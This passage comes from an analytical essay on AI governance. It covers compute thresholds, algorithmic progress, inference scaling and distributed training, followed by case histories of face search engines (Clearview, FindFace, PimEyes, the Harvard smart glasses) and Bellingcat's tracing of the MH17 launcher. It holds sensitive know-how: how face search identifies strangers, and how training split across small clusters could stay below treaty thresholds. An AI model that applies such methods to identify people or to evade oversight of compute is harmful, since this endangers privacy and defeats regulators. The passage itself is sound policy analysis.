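Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found signs of both effects in data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best models' training compute had risen nearly 5,000-fold, while the improvements in method that all developers shared were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But the compute needed to reach a fixed score of 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers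 and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. These last two figures depend on the one model that reached the score with the least compute at each date, so a model tuned for the test could exaggerate them. Such a low score is also weak evidence about dangerous abilities.

Small developers may also gain less from better methods than overall estimates of progress suggest. Earlier research estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. It attributes most of the rest to methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In its experiments, an older design needed 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach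 an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. If they hold, some of the progress that seems available to everyone benefits only developers who can afford large runs.

### When the followers catch up

A growing lead in compute may still stop mattering. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument with a formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

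L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, and 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute is used. Suppose two developers each start with a $1,000 training run of 10^20 FLOP. Each year, better hardware multiplies the effective compute of both by 1.4, and better methods multiply it by another 2.8. One developer keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, even though by the tenth year one developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other.

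This follows from diminishing returns, since both developers' losses approach the same minimum. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, shows that a small difference in loss can mean a small or a large difference in what people care about, depending on how it is measured. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on an examination, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, because both scores rise towards a limit. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

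The same improvement can appear to narrow or widen the gap between a leader and a follower, depending on the measure. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps and the follower's on 1 per cent. On a ten-step task, the leader succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the follower 90 per cent. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the success rates rise to 99.9 and 99 per cent, and the follower has almost caught up. But if the measure is the longest task each model completes half the time, the leader goes from about 690 steps to 6,900 and the follower from 69 to 690, so the gap between them grows tenfold.

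Harms also differ in how much they depend on further improvement. Once a cloned voice convinces a relative, making it better adds little. Pilz and colleagues give face recognition as an example of a performance ceiling, with error rates already down to one in a thousand on one standard set of photographs. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that reaching a fixed level may also be most of what matters for reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through important steps towards a weapon. Limiting a rival's computing power delays these abilities but does not prevent them. Other abilities depend on the opponent. An attacker facing a defender that keeps improving must be better than the defender at that moment, and the side with the larger budget may win every time.

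So in the long run, the building assumption is weakest for abilities with a ceiling and strongest for contests. Fogelson and colleagues stress that the gap can widen for years before it closes, and may never close if the leaders stop sharing improvements altogether.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend compute thresholds on modest grounds. A developer can estimate its training compute before training begins and at little expense, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Like other supporters, they value thresholds for sparing small firms. Thresholds are also harder to evade than tests of dangerous abilities, because cutting compute normally makes the model worse, while a developer could deliberately make its model do badly on a test.

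They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but each connection is loose. They therefore want to use the threshold only to identify which models deserve attention. A developer whose model exceeded it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the restrictions. Rules on discrimination, privacy or crime would not depend on compute.

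On their account, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP within 6.3 years to keep covering the ability in the worked example. The lower threshold would also cover universities and start-ups with a hundred chips. Raising the threshold would spare them but leave that ability unmonitored. Heim and Koessler do not settle whether the threshold should fall or rise. They think it might rise if models prove less dangerous than regulators feared, or if society gets better at coping with them.

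In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. She points out that nobody has justified 10^25 or 10^26 in particular, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

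These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure models in parameters, while the thresholds are set in operations. A small model may have been trained for long enough to use as much compute as a large one. By the formula given earlier, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as training 180 billion parameters on 670 billion tokens. Hooker's better argument is that developers can improve a model after training, for example by letting it reason in steps or search for documents. Researchers have estimated that such techniques can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and thresholds based on training compute don't account for most of them. Heim and Koessler accept a similar range, but they doubt that these techniques will let a small model overtake one trained with several orders of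 magnitude more compute.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, adds an economic objection. Banks want to grow, so a rule based on their size works against their wishes, but AI companies already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut it. A regulator who leaves the threshold alone will end up supervising much of the industry, while one who keeps raising it will cover only the largest companies, even as smaller firms soon match what those companies used to have.

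The obvious alternative is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, argues that every new model would then need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Most of the tests would be on models nobody expects to be dangerous. Other filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release.

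This is a good reply to people who would abolish thresholds, but Hooker instead proposes one that moves each year to catch the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures. That would still filter models, although someone would have to score them all to rank them. Transformer explicitly leaves aside what to do once an ability has spread to smaller models. Defenders of thresholds mainly want to detect new dangers, and the critics are mostly right that detecting a danger does not control it afterwards.

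### More computation after training

Reasoning models show how much a system can gain after pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built from it. OpenAI added reasoning training, likely using less than 10 per cent of the original pre-training compute, and let the model work longer on each answer. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high scored 77. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount of extra compute for pre-training would have made almost no difference. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

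Inference scaling means spending more computation each time a model runs. The simplest form is to let the model try repeatedly and keep an answer that passes a check. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then k tries succeed at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent try, 45 tries give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Real tries are less independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the method needs a reliable way to recognise success. When success can be recognised reliably, a user can get much more from a small model without any training, and thresholds on training compute do not capture this gain.

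This does not clearly favour small actors. Training is a one-time expense shared by all later users, but each user must pay for inference on every task. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if the best results come to depend on heavy spending per task, downloadable models will matter less, because few people could afford to run them at full strength. But Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord's finding that returns diminish sharply when models use more computation on longer tasks. A patient small actor might therefore get most of the benefit on a single target, while only a rich one could pursue thousands at once.

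### Training over many sites

Thresholds and treaties are also designed on the assumption that a large training run needs a large data centre. Distributed training instead splits the work among machines in different places that exchange updates over a network. Hooker warns that tracing the compute may be infeasible when the machines belong to many participants. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods of distributed training.

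MIRI's proposed treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the speeds used earlier, one such cluster performs about 10^23 FLOP in six months. In the same time, ten clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's threshold for a ban, a hundred could reach 10^25, and a thousand could reach 10^26. These are the minimum numbers of clusters, since they assume that slow connections between sites don't slow the work.

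Distributing a training run across clusters hides it from inspectors but doesn't make it cheaper. A hundred clusters contain 1,600 chips, and renting those for six months would cost about $14 million wherever they were. This supports Transformer's view that a company is unlikely to spend a fortune on a secret frontier model and lie to the government about it. The argument applies less well to volunteers who pool their machines, or to a state. It also weakens as better methods reduce the number of clusters needed.

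Hardware checks would not close this gap completely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips with a built-in processor that could prove to foreign governments how the chips have been used. They expect malicious actors could still obtain small amounts of computing power outside the system. They argue for the system because the most powerful models would remain inside it, and those models are the most likely source of international danger.

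### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks what would happen if governments decided in a few years that AI had become too dangerous and tried to stop its development. He describes four groups of changes that could make this impossible:

- Chips could spread to too many places for governments to find, or their owners could defeat the monitoring.
- Distributed training, better methods and inference scaling could make training thresholds useless.
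- Somebody could train or release a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Politics could get in the way, for example through economic dependence on AI, company lobbying, or distrust between the United States and China.

A government can reverse some of these changes, for example by repairing a monitoring system or reopening talks with a rival. But Barnett considers better methods and the existence of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a technique or prove that every copy of the model is gone.

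The difference between restricting training and restricting use is central to Barnett's argument. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.28 terabytes, so a model of that size would just fit on a cluster that the proposed treaty does not cover. To control the model's use, inspectors would have to watch every sixteen-chip cluster in the world.

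Deleting the model would not help much. Training leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and even a government that had deleted them all could not prove it to a rival. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from training such a model. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, he recommends that they start now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres.

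The argument is persuasive on the difference in difficulty, which follows from the number of chips. Its urgency depends on how soon a model could be catastrophically dangerous, a term Barnett uses broadly to include models that could speed up AI research or be modified into something harmful. Restraint would also burden small actors with no bad intentions. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from large data centres. That would make them easier to supervise, but also more dependent on the companies whose power Fogelson and colleagues expect to grow wherever the largest budget wins.

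### Can the leaders protect everyone else?

If the performance effect means that the largest developers always have the strongest systems, they could use those systems to defend everyone against people with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues give detecting cyberattacks and disinformation as examples. Even where performance has reached a ceiling, a large company can run many more copies of a model than an attacker can.

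For this to work, defenders must be able to use the stronger system to protect people. In software they often can, since a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, if users install the fix in time. Biology may be different, because, as Pilz and colleagues note, a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Similarly, a better face recognition system doesn't help a person whom a stranger has already identified with an adequate one. Defenders also need permission to act, and protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages.

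The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world where physics allows people to make nuclear weapons at home from simple materials. Governments' better weapons would not help much there, because some tiny fraction of people would want to cause mass destruction and existing institutions could not stop all of them beforehand.

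The risk of catastrophic misuse depends heavily on how many people have access to a technology, since defence has to succeed against every one of them. Suppose each holder independently has a one in a thousand chance of using it catastrophically in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 0.5 per cent with five holders and 63 per cent with a thousand.

Bostrom's argument shows that a stronger defender does not guarantee safety. It does not show that AI will produce a technology like the one in his thought experiment, which supposes that the use assumption is false by removing the need for the materials, skill and equipment that make real weapons difficult to build. His remedies, far more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance, would bring serious dangers of their own, including mass surveillance that an oppressive government could abuse. The reasonable conclusion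 is that defence by the leaders has to be judged one threat at a time.

### Time to adapt

Even if a capability is bound to spread, it takes some time to do so. Pilz and colleagues use "critical period" for the time between when a capability is discovered and when malicious actors gain access to it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has described a similar "adaptation buffer", which runs from when leading developers first reach a capability until it is widely available. She presents using this time as a more realistic goal than preventing the spread permanently.

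*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by when they work. Some make harmful use less likely, some block the harm when someone attempts it, and some limit or repair the damage. For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would still work if the knowledge were widespread. For voice fraud, a bank could stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity.

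In the worked example, a developer limited to 10^23 FLOP would reach the leader's present level after 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one. New laboratory rules might be ready in six years, but probably not in under two. In practice the wait can be much shorter, because people can download open-weight models without training anything, and according to Fogelson and colleagues these models have often matched closed ones within a year.

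The period is useful only if somebody knows it has begun. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the largest developers to test for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments. They also advise against publishing the parameters of advanced models, since publication ends the period immediately. But tests can miss some abilities, which may become apparent only after a model is widely available. Preparations then start when malicious actors already have the model.

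## Case histories: face search engines built by small teams

While Google and Facebook held back their face search tools, small companies in Russia, Poland and the United States built and released their own. These cases show how long a capability stays scarce when the first groups to have it withhold it but others can get what they need to build it.

### How face search works

A face search engine depends on a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Google researchers published one way to train such a network, FaceNet, in 2015. The training program takes three pictures at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. It adjusts the network so that the two lists for the same person are close together and the third is farther away. After millions of adjustments, the network can also do this for people who were not in the training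 pictures.

FaceNet uses 128 numbers per face. The distance between two faces, a and b, is the ordinary distance of school geometry, with 128 coordinates instead of two:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂₈ − b₁₂₈)²]

The engine treats two pictures as showing the same person if the distance is below a threshold the operator chooses. Because the network works on faces it has never processed, the operator can add pictures of a billion strangers to the database without retraining the network.

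Clearview AI's general counsel explained how the company's system works to a British tribunal, whose findings appear in the Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the pictures, along with each picture's web address, any caption and, on social media, the profile name. Other software discards pictures without a face. A neural network computes an embedding for every remaining face, and an index stores similar embeddings near one another so that a search can concentrate on the part of the index near the face being searched for.

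When a customer uploads a picture, the engine computes its embedding, finds the pictures with the closest embeddings and displays them with links to their sources. The network never outputs a name. The Australian privacy regulator, OAIC, explained in 2021 that the customer has to click through to the original page to learn more. Face search can identify people only because so many of them, or their friends and employers, have published their names alongside their photos.

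### False matches

However good the network is, some strangers look alike. The expected number of false candidates in a search is:

false candidates = N × f

N is the number of stored faces, and f is the false-match rate, the chance that two different people's faces fall within the threshold. The rates in the table are illustrations, not measurements of any product.

| Faces in the database | False candidates at one in a million | False candidates at one in a billion |
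|---|---|---|
| 1 million, as in a police file of mugshots | 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 billion, Clearview's figure in 2019 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 70 billion, its figure in 2026 | 70,000 | 70 |

An error rate that is tolerable for searching a police file is too high for a search of the whole internet. Even at one error per billion comparisons, a search of 3 billion faces would return at least one false candidate 95 per cent of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

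Suppose a man on a security camera has four photographs online and the engine finds them all. At that rate, the investigator sees about seven candidates, four of them correct. If the man has no photographs online, the investigator sees about three, all showing innocent people. The operator can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold, but the engine will then miss more true ones, especially with the dark or blurred pictures that police often have.

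A face database can also hold many images of the same person. ID Tech Wire reported in 2022 that Clearview did not know how many people were in its 30 billion images. A lookalike with twenty photographs online could appear in the results twenty times, and an investigator might take the repetition as confirmation of a match.

A face search engine picks out the people in an enormous database who most resemble the suspect, so an officer or witness who compares the pictures will often agree with the match, even when it is wrong. That agreement adds little, because the engine selected the candidate for that resemblance. Only other evidence, such as an alibi or a telephone record, can distinguish a wrongly identified person from the suspect. Kashmir Hill, the journalist who exposed Clearview, said in a talk published by UVA Law that police had arrested a handful of people for looking like someone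 else, and that investigators can rely too heavily on the computer's results. Those cases involved several face recognition systems, not only Clearview's.

Errors in the results can also persist after the search. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a case in which some of the results showed a different man and his family, and the Department of Homeland Security's internal databases then linked those images to the person under investigation.

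### The building of Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That, Clearview AI's technical founder, grew up in Australia, dropped out of college at 19 and moved to San Francisco. He started the company with Richard Schwartz, who had been an aide to Rudolph Giuliani when Giuliani was mayor of New York. Charles Johnson, a right-wing activist, also considers himself a co-founder, but Ton-That has denied that he is one, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022).

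The technical team was tiny. In her first article on the company, published in *The New York Times* in January 2020, Hill wrote that Ton-That had recruited a couple of engineers in 2016. One helped design the scraper, and another worked on a recognition algorithm derived from academic papers. Ton-That told Hill he "was standing on the shoulders of giants" and acknowledged his debt to earlier researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

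One of Ton-That's early sources of faces was Venmo, an American payment service whose home page showed real transactions as they happened, with users' profile pictures and links to their profiles. Hill told the digital rights group EFF that Ton-That's scraper visited the page every few seconds and collected millions of faces. Privacy advocates had complained for years that Venmo made transactions public by default, but they were worried about exposing people's spending rather than their faces. Ton-That's company also took pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and many other sites.

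The tribunal found that Clearview's own general scraper followed the standard instructions that websites use to keep search engines out, but the scrapers of outside contractors did not. Neither could get past a password. Clearview also did not copy some large platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, because the way their pages are built made it technically difficult. Modest obstacles therefore kept some pictures out of the database, though most sites had not set any up.

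Accounts of Clearview's early funding differ. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a $1.4 million round in 2017 that included the investor Peter Thiel. The Southern Poverty Law Center dates an initial $1 million, also with Thiel among the backers, to July 2018. These could be separate rounds or the same one. The company raised a further $7 million in December 2019, according to FinSMEs (2021). Biometric Update's *Clearview $30M Series B funding extends facial recognition investment hot streak* reports that by July 2021 the company had raised $38 million in total and investors valued it at $130 million.

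Clearview already had 3 billion faces when Hill learned of it in the autumn of 2019, before the $7 million round. If those dates are right, investors had put in at most about $2.4 million by then, or less than a tenth of a cent per picture. The founders' own money and payments from early customers would raise the total somewhat, but it would still be a fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading general-purpose model costs.

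The search engines also needed little computing power. A large published network for face recognition performs roughly 25 billion operations on each picture, so embedding 3 billion pictures takes about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the network on 10 million pictures, with twenty passes through the set and three times as many operations per picture, takes another 1.5 × 10^19. One V100, the old chip from Puri's simulations of fraud and disinformation, could do both jobs in about three weeks at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Failed experiments would multiply the time, and downloading and sorting the pictures is extra work. But the two jobs together take about 100,000 times less computation than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

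### From 3 billion pictures to 70 billion

In February 2022 Clearview told investors that it had more than 10 billion images, was adding 1.5 billion a month and could reach 100 billion within a year, making "almost everyone in the world" identifiable, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022). A month later it announced 20 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*, which is more than the stated growth rate would explain. Perhaps the earlier number was out of date, or a contractor delivered a large batch. Clearview reported 40 billion in November 2023 and 50 billion in June 2024. In 2026 Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, gives "70+ billion public images", still short of the 100 billion that Clearview had said it could reach by early 2023.

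These figures come from the company. The British tribunal accepted "tens of billions", so the order of magnitude is not in doubt.

Clearview's customers also changed. In its early years the company offered free trials to police forces, and a detective in Florida told Hill that he had heard of it on a mailing list for financial crime investigators. Fortune (2020) reported that the client list hackers stole in 2020 included 2,200 law enforcement agencies, and that Walmart and the National Basketball Association had also been clients. Clearview later told the Australian regulator that it served only governments. Its patent applications described other uses, such as finding out about somebody the user has just met through business or dating, so the restriction to governments is a policy choice rather than a technical limit.

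In 2025 shareholders voted Ton-That off the board of Clearview AI, the company he had started with a few others. Hal Lambert, an early investor who had become co-chief executive, said that the company was going "in a different direction". Biometric Update's *Clearview AI removes founder from board* describes that direction as the pursuit of contracts with the Trump administration. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement for access to the database, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement already had a contract worth $9.2 million, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026).

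Clearview is also testing InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that, after a face match, searches the web for the person's aliases, addresses, employers and associates and organises the results for an investigator. Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* in September 2026 that the tool was a prototype not yet available to police, and that the company would require a human to verify its findings. Such a tool could make a false match more harmful, because it would attach a detailed biography to the wrong face.

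### What Clearview claimed and what others tested

In *I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before*, Hill was sceptical of the "98.6% accuracy rate" that Clearview advertised in its early sales material. A single percentage does not distinguish between failing to find a person who is in the database and returning the wrong person, and it means little without the size of the database, as the arithmetic above shows. As further support, a confidential legal memo for police customers reported that lawyers at the firm of Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general who was working for Clearview, had tried the product and found it fast and accurate.

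Later checks cast doubt on other claims by Clearview. The company advertised a New York case as a success, but the New York Police Department told BuzzFeed News that Clearview had played no role in it. In June 2020 the chief executive estimated that 10 per cent of the stored images included data on where they were taken. The company searched 3 billion of them in January 2022 and found such data in 2 per cent.

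The best independent evidence that Clearview's small team had produced or adapted a first-rate algorithm comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from around the world. Clearview first submitted its algorithm in 2021, about two years after police started using the product. The algorithm ranked among the ten most accurate of more than 300 in a test of whether two photographs show the same person, and it later did well in NIST's search tests too.

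NIST's test searches cover at most about 12 million people, mostly in mugshots and similar pictures. Clearview's database has several thousand times as many images, many of them snapshots, and NIST does not test what happens when a police officer chooses among the results. Good evidence shows that Clearview's algorithm is accurate and that the product often finds people, but it is unknown how often a real search leads police to an innocent person.

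### FindFace and PimEyes

In 2016, before Clearview, FindFace let anyone photograph a stranger and search for that person among the profiles on VKontakte, a Russian social network with more than 200 million accounts. The app came from the Russian start-up NtechLab, and its maker presented it as a way to meet people, saying, "If you see someone you like, you can photograph them, find their identity" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Within weeks, members of an internet forum were using it to identify women who had appeared in pornography.

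NtechLab was still very small when its algorithm beat Google's in a public contest at the University of Washington the year before. In 2018 NtechLab withdrew its public app, FindFace, and concentrated on governments and businesses. FindFace needed much less data than Clearview because one social network had already gathered a large part of a country's faces and labelled them with names.

Two Polish programmers started PimEyes in 2017, and Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic from Georgia, later bought it. According to Hill, the company has its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates and its legal services somewhere in the Caribbean. Anyone can upload a photo of a face and see other pictures of the person. Customers needed a subscription to learn where the pictures appear, which was about $30 a month for 25 searches a day. The terms permit people to search only for themselves, but Hill found no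 technical measure enforcing this. One subscriber told her that he used PimEyes to find the real names of women in pornography, and then to look for naked pictures of his female Facebook friends.

PimEyes searched about 2.5 billion photographs when Hill tried it, far fewer than the 70 billion Clearview has. She looked up several colleagues, with their consent. PimEyes matched one in a medical mask and another in a hat and glasses, and it found a third in the background of a crowd around a basketball star. The trial shows that a stalker could find some people with the smaller database. It does not give an error rate, because a few journalists with many published photographs are not a fair sample of the public.

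### The Harvard glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected the camera in a pair of Meta's smart glasses to a computer that picked out faces and sent them to PimEyes. A language model extracted a likely name from the pages PimEyes returned, and people-search websites then supplied details such as a home address. The students demonstrated the system on strangers in public. They said they wanted to warn people, declined to release the code and published advice on how to opt out of the databases.

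Hill had already tried glasses that ran Clearview's app, so face search on glasses was not new. The students showed that ordinary customers could get every part of such a system. They trained no network and collected no faces, and in the terms used earlier, they rented everything. Their system worked well enough for a striking video, but nobody has measured how often it named the wrong person. It also depended on other companies, so if PimEyes had blocked their account, they would have needed another face search engine. Hill told EFF that there were several.

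### Restraint by the large firms

Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said publicly in 2011 that the company had built face search technology and decided to stop. Facebook's engineers built a similar tool. At an internal meeting in 2021, Andrew Bosworth, an executive at Facebook's parent company, Meta, called the ability to identify someone at a dinner party "hugely controversial" and said it needed public debate, IAPP reports. Hill recalls a federal workshop in Washington, years before Clearview, where industry representatives, officials and privacy advocates agreed that nobody should release an app to identify strangers.

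FindFace appeared about five years after Schmidt's statement. Restraint cannot explain all of the delay, because the algorithms of 2011 were much worse and a small team could not then have downloaded good ones. The large companies withheld the finished product but gave away much of what other people needed to make it. The algorithms improved partly because these companies published their research. Google described FaceNet openly in 2015, a year after Facebook did the same for DeepFace. Social networks also kept profile pictures public.

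Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Venmo did little to protect the pictures afterwards. They sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop, but Hill told EFF that, as far as she knew, none of them had sued and Clearview had not changed its practices.

Their restraint still had some value. Facebook held both private and public photographs, which users had tagged with names, and it could have offered a face search engine to billions of people at once. No start-up could match that data or reach. Millions of people were probably harder to identify for several years because Facebook did not offer such a search engine.

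But restraint works as a safeguard only if everyone who can build the capability holds back. Large companies had particular reasons to be careful, including their reputations and, in Facebook's case, fear that the product might be illegal. An unknown start-up had no reputation to protect and benefited from secrecy in its first years. As the ability to build something spreads to hundreds of groups, a promise among the first few covers a shrinking share of those who could build it. This reasoning would not apply to a model that only five companies could afford to train.

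### Which resources were scarce?

The algorithm and the computing power were not scarce, and an ordinary start-up could raise the money. Skill mattered more, because the work required adapting published research and building an index that could search billions of faces quickly. Clearview's custom databases, as the tribunal described them, took real engineering. But three unrelated small teams managed it within a few years of each other, so people with the necessary skill cannot have been very rare.

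Few established firms were willing to build a face search engine, but others were. Clearview also needed customers to trust it, so it offered free trials and hired a famous lawyer, Paul Clement. His memo assured police departments that using the product for its intended purpose was legal, when more than 200 agencies were already using it. PimEyes needed neither police contracts nor a famous lawyer, because it sold subscriptions to the public.

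In one sense, a database of billions of faces is itself scale. Ton-That told Biometric Update that the rate of successful searches kept improving as Clearview added photographs, and a person who is not in the database cannot be found. The collection is now the company's most valuable possession. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview, in its dispute with Britain's data protection regulator, argues that an order to delete data could end its business. A newcomer would also find some sites harder to scrape than they were in 2017.

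404 Media reports that Clearview also tried to buy mugshots and Social Security numbers from another company, but the deal collapsed in a dispute over how useful the data was.

But the size of a database is a poor guide to the size of the organisation behind it. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, 3 billion pictures fill 300 terabytes, which would cost about $6,000 a month to store in a commercial cloud at two cents per gigabyte. Seventy billion would cost about $140,000 a month. The embeddings are much smaller. At 128 four-byte numbers per face, embeddings for 3 billion faces take up about 1.5 terabytes and fit on a consumer hard drive. Ton-That said that storing and searching 40 billion images cost 36 per cent less than 30 billion had, which would mean the cost per image had fallen by about half.

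The building assumption therefore fails for face search if scale means computing power, money or staff. It holds in a weaker form if scale means data, since someone had to collect billions of pictures, but the pictures were public and a few people could collect them. A regulator who wanted a threshold for such systems would do better to base it on the number of faces in the database than on the number of computing operations. A threshold of a billion faces would have covered both Clearview and PimEyes. It would not have covered the two students, who had no database of their own, but it would have covered the company whose search engine they used.

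## Case histories and tests: identifying and locating people from public data

The Harvard students' glasses could find a stranger's name and address because a program combined facts from several public websites. Investigators call this open-source investigation, or OSINT, and small groups did it by hand for years before language models could help.

### Tracing a missile launcher

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. That same month Eliot Higgins, a British blogger whose hobby was using Google Earth to locate scenes of fighting, founded an investigative group called Bellingcat. By November the group had published strong evidence that the launcher came from the Russian army.

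Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) starts from photographs and videos, many posted online by local people. They showed a Buk, a tracked vehicle that fires anti-aircraft missiles, on the back of a lorry. The investigators worked out where each was taken and used shadows to estimate or check the time. The launcher was in Donetsk that morning and in the town of Torez at about 12:30. An hour later it was off the lorry in Snizhne, and a video showed it driving south out of the town. The missile hit the plane at 4:20 p.m. In a video that Ukraine's interior ministry published the next day, at least one of the launcher's four missiles was missing.

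Other evidence pointed to the farmland south of Snizhne. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015) describes a photograph of a smoke trail that led back to the area, where two visiting reporters found a field with a burnt corner. The corner was still intact in a satellite picture from July 16.

To learn where the launcher had come from, the team collected 16 videos of a military convoy that drove from Kursk, in Russia, towards the Ukrainian border in June. One launcher appeared in eight of them, with painted markings in the same positions as on the launcher in Donetsk. The rubber skirts above a Buk's tracks tear and bend with use, so their outline can help identify a launcher. The outline in the June videos matched the one in Donetsk except for one kink. The investigators reasoned that damage sticking outwards would distort the outline in a photograph taken at an angle, and they found such damage in that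 place in two of the June videos. Number plates in the convoy also matched those in photographs that soldiers of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade had posted.

No single clue would have been enough, but others could check most of them, and several people did. Reporters visited the places in the pictures. The official Joint Investigation Team published the same route in an appeal for witnesses, and in 2018 it also traced the launcher to the 53rd Brigade.

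Some of the supporting evidence was not originally public, such as telephone calls that Ukraine's security service had intercepted. Another well-known Bellingcat case depended much more on non-public material. In 2018 the group identified a suspect in the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, after it and a partner obtained the man's passport file, according to The Daily Beast's *One of the Skripal Suspects Identified as Russian GRU Colonel*.

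This work needs little equipment but a lot of labour. By late 2015 Bellingcat had spent a year on the 53rd Brigade alone and had identified more than 200 soldiers' social media profiles. The Conflict Intelligence Team, which studies the Russian armed forces in a similar way, had only five members in 2022. Lighthouse Reports, a larger professional newsroom, spent €2.4 million in total, 70 per cent of it on staff, according to its *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). That is tiny compared with the budget of an AI company or an intelligence agency, but far more than a stalker or a petty fraudster could spend on one victim.

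### The Strava map

Strava, a company whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' routes in 2017. The map carried no names. It combined a billion activities covering 27 billion kilometres, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities*. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian university student, noticed that it showed American military bases. Fortune (2018) explained that soldiers in war-torn regions had been wearing fitness trackers.

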